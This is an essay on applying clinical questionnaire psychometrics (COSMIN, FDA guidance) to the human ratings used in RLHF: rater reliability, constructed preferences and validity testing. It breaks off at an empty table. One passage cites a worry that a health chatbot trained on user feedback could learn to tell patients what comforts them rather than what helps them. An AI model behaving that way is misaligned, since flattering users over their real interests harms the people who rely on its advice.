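# Applying patient-reported outcome psychometrics to human feedback used in AI training

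## How clinical questionnaires are tested and how human feedback trains models

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as pain, fatigue or mathematical ability. Medical researchers use it to decide whether a questionnaire that patients fill in can count as evidence about a treatment. AI developers train models on human feedback, which is people's judgements of a model's responses, given as comparisons, ratings or thumbs-up votes. Medicine has established tests for its questionnaires, so it is reasonable to ask how human feedback would do on the same tests.

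Suppose patients in a trial of a pain drug rate their worst pain over the past 24 hours from 0 to 10 every evening. Statisticians average each patient's scores for the seven days before the week-12 visit, then compare the averages of patients on the drug with those of patients on a placebo. If the drug group does better, the manufacturer may be able to cite the result on the drug's label. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on measuring how patients feel and function. It uses a seven-day average like this one as its example of an endpoint, the precisely defined variable that a trial analyses.

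Suppose a contractor working as a rater reads a question for a chatbot and two responses to it, A and B, and prefers A. The developer stores the question with A marked as chosen and B as rejected, and pools this record with many thousands of others. The developer uses the pool to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will rate higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until the reward model predicts higher ratings for its responses. Nobody reports the rater's choice as a result, and its only effect is a slight change in how the chatbot responds.

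A patient's pain score and a rater's choice are both quick subjective judgements, but two differences affect how far the clinical tests apply to human feedback. The patient reports on her own body, while the rater judges a text, often one she did not ask for. The rater's choice is also used to change the chatbot, whereas the pain score does not change the drug.

### Nine properties of a clinical questionnaire

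The patient's answer is a patient-reported outcome (PRO), a report of a patient's health that comes directly from the patient, usually through a questionnaire. The construct is the quality the questionnaire is meant to measure, here pain. The instrument is the whole measuring procedure, including the instructions, questions (or items), response options and scoring rule.

Researchers can easily choose an instrument before defining the construct it should measure. Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of "disability" in *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*. The World Health Organization's definition includes impairments, limits on activity and restrictions on taking part in life. An older definition by the sociologist Saad Nagi covers only a pattern of behaviour that develops when someone lives with a long-term impairment.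 Two questionnaires labelled as measures of disability could therefore measure different things.

The word "reliability" had a similar problem. Researchers used it interchangeably with reproducibility, repeatability, agreement, precision, variability, consistency and stability, and some also used "agreement" for a separate property. An international group of measurement researchers founded COSMIN in 2005 partly to clear this up. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, read a summary of everyone's answers and arguments, and answer again. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues invited 91 experts, of whom 43 took part, and counted a point as settled when at least 67% of the panel agreed (*The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions*, 2010).

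The panel arrived at three domains. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement is free from error, validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct it claims to measure, and responsiveness is the ability to detect change. COSMIN now lists nine measurement properties within these domains. The right-hand column of the table illustrates each with an imaginary fatigue questionnaire.

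| Domain | Property | Definition | What a test might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Internal consistency | How strongly the items relate to one another | Patients who report tiredness on one item tend to report it on the others |
| Reliability | Reliability | The share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients | Patients whose fatigue is stable answer twice, two weeks apart |
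| Reliability | Measurement error | The part of a score, systematic or random, that does not come from true change in the construct | Researchers count how many points a stable patient's score moves |
| Validity | Content validity | How well the content reflects the construct | Patients judge whether the items are relevant, complete and clear |
| Validity | Structural validity | How well the scores reflect the dimensions of the construct | Items on physical and on mental fatigue form two separate groups |
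| Validity | Hypotheses testing | Whether scores behave as researchers predicted beforehand | Patients in chemotherapy report more fatigue than healthy people |
| Validity | Cross-cultural validity, or measurement invariance | Whether items work the same way in another language or group | Men and women with equal fatigue give similar answers |
| Validity | Criterion validity | How well scores match a "gold standard" | A short version gives nearly the same scores as the full one |
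| Responsiveness | Responsiveness | The ability to detect change in the construct over time | Scores fall in patients whose fatigue has lifted |

The panel had trouble with two of these definitions, and both disputes bear on AI feedback. The experts first agreed that reliability meant getting the same results on separate occasions. The organisers then noticed that this did not fit the statistics the panel preferred, which show how well an instrument tells patients apart. If nearly every patient scores 5 today and 5 again next week, the results repeat almost perfectly, but the questionnaire hardly distinguishes between patients. The final definition therefore concerns the share of variation that reflects real differences between patients, and COSMIN's usual pass mark of 0.70 refers to that kind of coefficient. *Measuring what matters in healthcare* (Swan, Speyer and colleagues, 2023) warns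 clinicians that reliability statistics are no evidence of validity, which is whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure.

The other dispute was over responsiveness. The panel agreed that it is a form of validity, the validity of a change in score rather than of a single score, and gave it a separate domain mainly for clarity. The organisers removed the word "important" from an early definition, which had referred to detecting "important" change, after comments from panel members. How much change matters to patients is a question about interpreting scores, and any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. An instrument can therefore be responsive before its minimal important difference, the smallest difference in score that matters to the people concerned, is known. Mokkink and colleagues require responsiveness of an instrument used to follow patients over time, but not of one used only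 to distinguish between patients at a single moment.

*COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) puts content validity first among the nine measurement properties. Under the guideline, reviewers stop assessing a questionnaire and do not recommend it if good evidence shows that it has the wrong content, however good its other statistics are.

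Many clinical questionnaires would fail this first test. Mokkink and colleagues cite a review of quality-of-life questionnaires for people with diabetes, in which only 27% of the diabetes-specific ones had sufficient content validity. Other properties often go untested. *Interictal burden in migraine*, a 2026 review of questionnaires about life between migraine attacks, found 19 studies that tested hypotheses about scores, one that tested whether scores repeat over time, and none that estimated measurement error. Human feedback could fall well short of the clinical standard and still be no worse than many questionnaires in current use.

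### The FDA's eight-part rationale

A regulator has a narrower problem than a reviewer of questionnaires. It has to decide whether one instrument can support one claim about one product. The FDA therefore asks the company that runs a trial to state the construct, which the agency calls the "concept of interest", and the context of use: the population, setting and purpose for which people will interpret the scores. The company then gives a rationale for reading the scores that way. The FDA lists eight components that such a rationale is likely to need:

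- **A.** This type of assessment (a patient's own report, a clinician's report or another type) suits the construct, for stated reasons.
- **B.** The instrument captures all the important parts of the construct.
- **C.** Whoever administers the instrument does so appropriately.
- **D.** Respondents understand the instructions and items as the developer meant them.
- **E.** The scoring method is appropriate for the construct.
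- **F.** Things other than the construct do not influence the scores too much.
- **G.** Measurement error does not influence the scores too much.
- **H.** The scores correspond to an aspect of health that matters to patients.

Component A can change what a trial measures. Adolescents can rate their own pain, so a trial can use a patient-reported outcome. Because children aged two or under can't do this, and the FDA discourages adults from answering as if they were the child, a trial in that age group would have to measure pain behaviours that an observer can see. The construct is then visible signs of pain rather than pain itself, and the company has to explain how those signs reflect pain.

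The usual evidence for component D comes from cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask patients what they took each item to mean and how they arrived at their answer. The developer should write down each item's intended meaning beforehand so that researchers can compare patients' interpretations with it.

Component E depends on the distinction between reflective and composite models. In a reflective model, one underlying condition causes all the answers, so they should correlate. For example, poor mobility makes both stairs and long walks difficult. In a composite model, the items together define the construct, as washing, dressing and eating make up basic daily living, and they need not correlate. Mokkink and colleagues therefore treat internal consistency and structural validity as irrelevant for composite constructs, and content validity as even more important. Anyone who wants to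 run the nine tests on ratings of "helpfulness" first has to decide which kind of construct helpfulness is.

Under component G, companies should look for the most likely sources of error. For a PRO, these are changes over time in the scores of stable patients and differences between similar items. For a clinician's report, the FDA adds differences between raters. A rater of AI responses is closer to the clinician in this respect, because a second rater can judge the same response, whereas only the patient can feel the pain they report.

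The FDA and COSMIN define validity differently. The COSMIN panel kept content, construct and criterion validity separate, with 77% in favour, because researchers test them with different designs and methods. The FDA follows the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work of three American professional associations, and treats validity as a single concept, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. What researchers used to call content validity is now evidence for component B. Correlations with measures of something related (convergent evidence) and differences between groups already known to differ are evidence for component H. The disagreement seems smaller in practice than in the terminology, because COSMIN classifies the studies researchers can run and the FDA describes the argument those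 studies must support.

Under the single-argument view, an instrument can be called valid only for a stated purpose. The FDA expects more evidence for components that are more uncertain, so a single item about worst pain needs little evidence that it covers its construct, while a questionnaire on physical function needs much more. Changing an instrument can reopen the question of whether it is valid. For example, the FDA considers that lengthening the recall period from one day to seven may in effect create a new measure.

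The guidance is not legally binding. The word "should" in it indicates a recommendation, and a company can take another approach that satisfies the statutes. The FDA issued the guidance in October 2025 as the third in a series of four, replacing a draft from June 2022.

The fourth guidance covers how to build an endpoint from an instrument's scores and how to tell whether a treatment effect is large enough to matter to patients. It is still a draft, as far as the public record shows. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*, by the FDA officials Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026), gave its status in April 2026 as a draft of April 2023. No final version appears in the FDA's *newly added guidance documents*, which lists documents from January to 20 October 2026. This matters for the comparison with AI because none of the eight components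 addresses whether scores change when patients do, and the FDA leaves the question of whether an endpoint can detect a treatment effect to the fourth guidance. COSMIN therefore offers the firmer standard on responsiveness.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers.

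Training on human feedback starts with data collection. The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and raters compare them under written instructions. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has material current to 2026, developers usually buy this work from specialist firms. A typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches while the two sides are still narrowing down the task. The rating instrument is therefore tried out in the same few weeks that the data are collected, which a clinical researcher would find odd. The FDA advises companies not to evaluate a new instrument for the first time in the trial meant to win approval, because by then it may be too late to learn that the instrument does not work.

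The second step is to fit the reward model, which assigns each response a number, its reward. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give even odds, and if rA is higher than rB by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing A. To fit the reward model, the training program computes the probability that the current model gives to each recorded choice, then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible overall. A choice that the model gave a 27% chance leads to a larger adjustment than one it gave a 73% chance.

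In the formula, only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged. Unlike a pain score of 6, which has at least a rough meaning by itself, a reward of 6 means something only in comparison with another reward. This fits what raters do, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen response is often just the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. The formula also has no term for the rater, so when two people disagree about the same pair, a standard reward model can only treat the disagreement as chance, even if each would give the same answer every time.

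Third, the developer uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model's predictions become less trustworthy for text unlike what the raters compared. For much the same reason, they prefer comparisons between responses from the model in training, or a closely related one, and collect more as the model changes. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

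Direct preference optimisation trains the language model without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with these changes in probability in place of the reward.

The feedback itself takes several forms:

- **Pairwise choice.** The rater picks the better of two responses. Some interfaces also allow a tie, as did an early version of Arena, a public site where people compare models.
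- **Graded choice.** The rater also marks how much better it is. A five-point version runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic used eight points in its early work, which rules ties out.
- **Rating scale.** The rater scores one response alone, say from 1 to 5. Developers can turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated response with a randomly picked lower one.
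- **Slider.** The rater marks a point along a line. The clinical equivalent is the visual analogue scale, which the FDA generally advises against.
- **Thumbs.** A user votes a single response up or down in the course of ordinary use. Some training methods can learn from such votes without any pairs.

Training is usually based on choices, while ratings more often serve as extra information. Much of what raters record is discarded before training. In the Anthropic work and other projects, developers reduced graded choices to a plain A or B before fitting the reward model, so "slightly better" and "far better" counted the same. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science and says the effects of small interface changes are not well studied. Clinical rules would require attention to such changes. The FDA counts formatting as part of the instrument, and COSMIN treats a new response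 scale as a new version with its own properties to test, so the five-point and eight-point scales would count as two instruments.

### Where developers still use human feedback

Human feedback is now one of several sources of training signal. An AI judge can compare responses in place of a human rater, with or without a rubric (a written list of criteria for checking each response). In some domains, software can check whether a response is correct. It can verify the solution to a mathematics problem, or confirm that each sentence of a poem starts with the letter g if the user asked for that. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use no human data and rely on AI feedback or somebody else's reward model instead, which is understandable when serious data collection costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

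Developers still use human judgement where no such check exists and "better" means clearer, safer or more helpful. Lambert writes that professional workforces currently generate the datasets for the most popular language models. Users supply more data through side-by-side choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in products, although developers may use these only to compare models rather than train them. Most spending on human data other than comparisons now goes to writing prompts and to tasks at the edge of what models can do. Some people take the growth of AI feedback as evidence that human feedback is losing importance.

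Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, and as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Outsiders who want to apply the tests used for clinical questionnaires to human feedback have to use published sets like these, and the data behind the leading commercial models could do better or worse on the same tests.

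## What a rating of an AI response is meant to measure

The argument for holding human feedback to clinical standards has three premises, each open to challenge. The first is that developers treat feedback as evidence of some quality in a response, such as helpfulness. The second is that it is measurement to use people's answers as evidence of a quality nobody can observe directly. The third is that anyone who bases important decisions on a measurement should check it first.

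Developers' instructions to raters suggest that developers do treat feedback as evidence of a quality. In 2022 OpenAI released the instructions it had given raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. In *Lecture 8*, a talk based on the textbook, Lambert describes pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. A company would be unlikely to explain these qualities to its raters unless it took their ratings as evidence of them.

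A developer who cares only whether training on feedback produces a better model still needs a way to tell that the model has improved. Where software can't check the answers, that usually means asking people to compare responses again, so the developer relies on human judgments as a measurement during evaluation instead. Lambert thinks practice has moved towards this view of feedback, with the aim shifting from aligning models with human preferences to making them effective.

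Feedback is less obviously a measurement, because some judgements, such as votes in an election, decide a matter rather than measure anything. A poll of users might be a vote on how a chatbot should behave, in which case the important questions are who may vote and how to count the votes. Most paid rating is not a vote, because a buyer who throws out early batches when the raters had not yet learned the task is treating their answers as right or wrong, which nobody does with votes.

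It is difficult to decide how much to check a measurement before using it. The FDA asks for more evidence when there is more uncertainty, and may also consider how much collecting it would burden patients and product development. A single rating changes a model very little, and random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but systematic errors do not. If raters mistake length for thoroughness, more ratings only reinforce that mistake in the reward model.

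*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback often fails to reflect genuine preferences, and suggests that repeating even a small set of items would give developers some information about the quality of their data. It leaves open whether acting on such checks produces better reward models, so the case for them rests more on prudence than on proven gains. Developers seem to do little of this checking at present. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no statistics on agreement between raters in their methods sections.

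### Whether anything lies behind a choice

A rater's choice between two AI responses may not show which one she prefers. She may choose response A because the instructions favour it, or because her shift is nearly over. Some economists would object that a preference is simply what a person chooses, so there is no hidden quantity for her choice to measure or get wrong. The economist Amartya Sen argued against this view in 1973, saying that choice and preference are different things.

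There is also experimental evidence against the view, which the psychologist Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one study, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered visitors to a Las Vegas casino two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the long shot.

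These people preferred the safer bet by one method and the long shot by the other. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with a list of 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so the effect is not a fixed feature of human judgement. But a rater who compares two AI responses only once gets no such training.

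Slovic compares measuring preferences with weighing objects. Two objects rank in the same order whether they are placed on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. Preferences often lack this property, which researchers call procedure invariance. Anyone who defines a preference as just a choice must therefore specify which procedure counts, because a rater who picks A in a comparison might well give B the higher score when rating each response alone.

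Developers also assume more than the recorded choices show when they fit a reward model. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is then 1 above B's and 2 above C's, so raters should choose A over C 88% of the time. The actual rate may differ, and if raters choose C over A more often than not, no three rewards can fit all three preferences. Lambert lists such cycles, along with preferences that drift or depend on framing, among the reasons the standard conditions for reducing preferences to a single number hardly ever hold in RLHF.

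Even if the objection is right and a choice reflects nothing beyond itself, the developer still uses it to predict choices by other people and about other responses, and has to show that those predictions are accurate.

### The rater as patient or as clinician

What a rating measures also depends on who gives it. Suppose a woman finds a lump in her neck one night and asks a chatbot whether it could be cancer. She reads in the reply that most such lumps are glands swollen by an infection, that they usually go down within a couple of weeks, and that she should see a doctor if hers doesn't. She gives it a thumbs-up because she stopped panicking, slept, and knew what to do next.

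A nurse paid by the developer to rate responses gives the same reply 2 out of 5 because it did not ask about night sweats or weight loss, and did not mention that a hard or growing lump needs an earlier appointment.

Neither answer is wrong. The woman is reporting what the reply did for her, including how she slept, which the nurse cannot know. The nurse is judging how well the reply would serve anyone who might send that message, and can notice omissions that the woman cannot. If the developer records both answers under "helpful" and trains on them together, the reward model cannot represent that they answer different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting at the time rather than what helps them in the long run.

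The woman's thumbs-up resembles a patient-reported outcome. The FDA says a patient's own report is likely the best choice for measuring feelings that only the patient can know, and for measuring how symptoms affect daily life. The nurse's score resembles a clinician-reported outcome. For these, the FDA also asks whether different clinicians score the same patient alike, and whether one clinician would score an unchanged patient the same way again. It recommends that companies train and certify these raters, give refresher courses during the trial, and, where feasible, hide from them which treatment each patient received. The equivalent for AI would be to hide which model wrote each response.

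The FDA warns researchers not to assume that a skin disease scale tested on photographs works equally well when a clinician sees the patient in person. This warning is especially relevant to paid raters, who read a transcript of someone else's problem, much as a clinician might rate a skin condition from a photograph.

The nurse could also end up in a weaker position than either a patient or a clinician if she is asked how helpful the user would find the reply, because she has to answer as if she were the user. This is a proxy report, which the FDA discourages adults from giving for a young child. A parent can report how often the child held their stomach instead of how bad the pain was. Similarly, the nurse could report whether the reply says when to seek urgent care instead of how reassured the user would feel.

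In the FDA's hypothetical trial for a skin disease, patients report their pain and itching while clinicians score the lesions, and the company must show that the clinicians' scores correspond to the patients' symptoms. By the same reasoning, a developer who relies on paid raters would need to show that their scores correspond to how users fare. Lambert lists as an open question whether judgements made as paid work carry over to end users.

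### Helpfulness as one quality or several ingredients

Whoever the rater is, "helpful" can refer to several qualities of a reply, including accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and kindness. The developer has to decide how these qualities relate to helpfulness. The reflective model would fit if one underlying quality caused all of them, and the composite model would fit if they together make up helpfulness.

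One way to choose between a reflective and a composite model is to imagine changing one feature and ask whether the others would change too. If a patient's mobility improves, climbing stairs and taking long walks should both get easier. Correcting a wrong dose in a chatbot's reply, by contrast, makes the reply more accurate but no warmer or clearer. Accuracy and warmth may still go together across many responses, because better chatbots tend to improve on both, but that doesn't mean they share a cause within a single response. The composite model therefore seems to fit helpfulness as a whole better. A reflective model could still work for a narrower part of it, such as clarity, and the FDA accepts instruments that mix the two models.

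The correct weights for a composite score can't be found in the data, and raters who agree on every component can still prefer different replies. Suppose two raters both give reply A 5 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and reply B 3 for accuracy and 5 for warmth. The first rater weights accuracy and warmth equally and prefers B, by 8 points to 7. The second counts accuracy double and prefers A, by 12 to 11.

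When a questionnaire combines several items into one score, the FDA expects its developer to justify the choice of items and the way they are combined. Adding up the answers implies equal weights, which a company might defend with evidence that patients consider the items equally important. In a pairwise comparison of AI responses, the rater weighs different qualities in her head, and nobody records the weights. The FDA says that a single item may not need a measurement model, and an AI developer could argue that an overall choice between two responses is a single item. But the FDA's examples of single items, such as the worst pain in the past 24 hours, are much narrower than an overall choice.

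The weights may also vary within one person, depending on how the question is asked. Slovic describes a study in which people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic concluded that people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching values, and they counted rating scales as a form of matching. If raters of AI responses behave the same way and consider accuracy most important, they would give it more weight in a pairwise choice than in a score from 1 to 5.

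### The rater's own view or a rule

A developer can leave the weights to the rater or set them in the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive rating works like a survey of raters' beliefs, while prescriptive rating asks raters to apply a belief specified in the guidelines instead of their own. A social media company uses the prescriptive approach when it wants posts judged by its content policy.

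What a disagreement between raters means depends on whether they are applying a rule or giving their own views. When raters apply a rule, they disagree because somebody misapplied it or because the rule is unclear, and the developer should find out which. A disagreement between raters giving their own views may be a real difference of opinion or a slip, and the data alone may not show which. For ratings of the second kind, agreement statistics show at best how subjective the task is, and a majority vote discards the information the developer set out to collect.

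To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
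| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

An agreement rate of 74% is only slightly better than chance, since the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The group with the short definition is the most instructive for AI feedback, because its members were supposed to apply a criterion but agreed no better than people giving their own opinions, and disagreed about much the same posts. A developer who defines "helpful" in a sentence and asks for the better response may therefore get personal opinions while believing that the raters are following a standard. The experiment covered one topic and one yes-or-no question, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for comparisons of chatbot responses.

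Detailed guidelines can also make people agree on a bad rule as easily as on a good one, and they never cover every case. Descriptive rating needs dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item to give a fair picture of opinion. Röttger and colleagues argue that either approach can work, and that the usual mistake is not choosing between them. Data collected without that choice neither represent the range of people's beliefs nor reflect one belief applied consistently.

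### Answers without an opinion behind them

Asking for the rater's own view only makes sense if the rater has one. The political scientist Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that many people answer survey questions on which they have no view. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

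The pattern of answers over time suggested that people had not simply changed their minds. If opinions had shifted gradually, the second interview should have predicted the third better than the first did, because it was closer in time, but both predicted it equally well. The only plausible explanation Converse could find was that some people held a view that never changed and the rest answered at random. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. It fitted other questions less well, apparently because a small third group had really changed sides.

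This is a problem for anyone who collects ratings, because people can answer consistently without having an opinion. Under Converse's model, 13 in 20 people would give the same answer twice if 30% had a fixed view and 70% flipped a coin. A quarter of the coin-flippers would give the same answer in three interviews, so they would make up more than a third of the people who looked perfectly consistent.

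To check whether bad wording explained the unstable answers, Converse looked separately at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable. Because the same question worked only for people who cared about the subject, Converse concluded that reliability depends on the respondent as well as the question. AI developers should likewise expect a rating task to work only for some combinations of rater and topic.

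Political scientists now call such answers non-attitudes. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention. Raters may give fewer non-attitudes than Converse's respondents, because comparing two texts is more concrete than taking a position on federal housing policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for responses that clearly differ in quality, but worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

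Slovic's account of constructed preferences concerns people who do have some basis for an answer. Slovic illustrates it with a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," and thinks the evidence on preferences mostly favours this view. When a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, people put together an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling one they already hold.

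The casino bets show how this can happen. People asked to price a bet in dollars tend to start from the dollar prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, so the long shot looks more valuable. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The answers therefore depended on real features of the bets rather than chance, but the question influenced how much each feature counted.

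This changes the questionnaire designer's job. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that designers of surveys on environmental values should work as architects building a defensible judgement rather than as archaeologists uncovering one. For AI feedback, this would favour taking raters through the relevant considerations before asking for a verdict. It also makes the developer partly responsible for the verdict.

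### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas in a classification of the answers that raters give:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Wide swings on content that gives no reason for them | Exclude it or give it less weight |
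| Constructed preference | The rater assembles a judgement from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording, or when several considerations conflict | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The procedure failed, for example because the rater misread the task | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the instrument or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Answers stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings | Train on it, and preserve real differences between raters |

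They also put the problem in symbols. Let θ be a rater's preference between two responses: 1 for A, 0 for B, or ∅ for no preference. The developer never sees θ, only an answer r, which depends on both θ and the conditions c (the time, the wording, and the order of the responses). A single answer of "A" is compatible with all three values of θ, so the developer has to ask again under different conditions to begin to tell them apart.

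Defenders of current methods reasonably reply that their models already account for inconsistency. Random utility models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry, treat each choice as a stable value plus some chance variation. If a rater picks A 75% of the time, the model records a modest preference for A, a difference in reward of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They object that the models cannot distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that follow something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses on the screen.

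The damage this does depends on the kind of error. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a real preference and choose A 90% of the time, while the other 40 choose at random. A then wins 74% of the comparisons. The reward model still ranks A higher, but the difference in reward shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0. Random choices therefore reduce the difference without reversing it, and the reduction is largest on topics where the fewest raters have a preference.

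Systematic errors are worse. If a rater always picks the response on the left, and A appears on the left 75% of the time, the formula gives A an advantage of 1.1, the same as if the rater had really preferred A 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues report a systematic pattern in one public dataset of harm ratings, where less consistent raters tended to judge content as less harmful. They acknowledge that more elaborate models can include terms for individual raters and items, but someone still has to decide whether a given pattern reflects a value to learn or an error to remove.

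The classification is weakest where Ghafouri and colleagues had to judge whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, which they admit was a matter of interpretation. They counted inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. But a rater might find cheerful greetings charming on some days and irritating on others, which could explain the inconsistency.

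Consistency checks also cannot detect when a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", because she will give the same answers next week, under any wording and in any order. Her preference is genuine, but it may not be about the quality the developer wanted to measure.

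## Whether ratings reflect the intended quality (validity)

If a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", a developer can detect this only by comparing her ratings with independent evidence, such as an expert's check of the facts or a record of what the user did next. Medical researchers make the same kind of comparison when they test whether a questionnaire is valid.

### Four tests of validity

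A mobility questionnaire for people with arthritis has content validity if its items cover the activities that matter to these patients, and little else. If it covers walking and stairs but omits getting out of a chair, a drug that helps only with getting out of a chair will seem to have no effect. Researchers usually find such gaps by interviewing patients, although the FDA accepts that clinicians or other experts may have to judge the content when the construct is further from patients' daily lives. In AI feedback, the equivalent question is whether the rating task covers everything that makes a response helpful. A task that gives raters 30 seconds and no way to look anything up leaves out accuracy, even if its instructions tell raters to assess it.

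Structural validity concerns how answers to different items group together. If answers about gripping and lifting form a separate group from answers about walking and climbing stairs, a single mobility score combines two different abilities. For AI feedback, researchers would test whether ratings of accuracy, clarity and warmth form one group or several. Helpfulness is probably a composite of several qualities, in which case this test applies only to its narrower parts.

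Researchers test construct validity by predicting how scores will behave before they see the data. For example, patients' scores on a mobility questionnaire should correlate strongly with how far they can walk in six minutes and only weakly with their scores on a memory test. Similarly, raters should score a response lower after someone inserts a factual error into it, and their scores should not depend on who they think wrote it. COSMIN also counts structural validity as part of construct validity.

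Criterion validity requires a gold standard. This is easy to find for a shortened mobility questionnaire, which researchers can compare with the full version. For AI responses, software can provide a gold standard for mathematics problems, but nothing comparable exists for advice about a lump in the neck. More often, researchers use human judgement as the gold standard for testing a cheaper substitute, such as an AI judge.

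### The limits of a single choice

A choice between two responses doesn't record which qualities the rater considered, so the developer can't tell from the data whether raters' judgements covered the intended content, although they can interview some of the raters. Structural validity is even harder to test because it concerns correlations between items, and an overall choice is only one item.

Researchers can partly work around this by measuring features of the responses, such as length, and calculating how well each one predicts raters' choices. This shows which features are correlated with raters' preferences, but not whether raters were responding to those features or to something that accompanies them.

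Raters could instead score each response for accuracy, completeness, clarity and warmth before giving an overall verdict. The developer could then estimate how much each quality counts towards the verdict, or combine the scores using weights it has chosen and can defend. If the four scores predicted the verdict poorly, that would suggest the list had left something out.

The extra items take time and also change the overall scores. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that people who first checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. A developer who wants raters to consider errors might welcome this, but the scores would no longer be comparable with those collected without the error check.

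### Accuracy and warmth, each measured twice

With several items, researchers can also look for a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences her judgement of separate qualities. A rater who likes a chatbot's friendly tone may give it a higher score for accuracy without checking anything. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920.

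The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix to look for this. Researchers measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose one group of raters scores 200 responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for warmth. A second group compares the same responses in pairs, choosing the more accurate and then the warmer of each pair, and the developer scores each response by the percentage of comparisons it won on each quality. Each response then has four scores, which give six correlations. The values below are invented.

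| Pair of scores | What the two scores share | Sound instrument | Halo effect |
|---|---|---|---|
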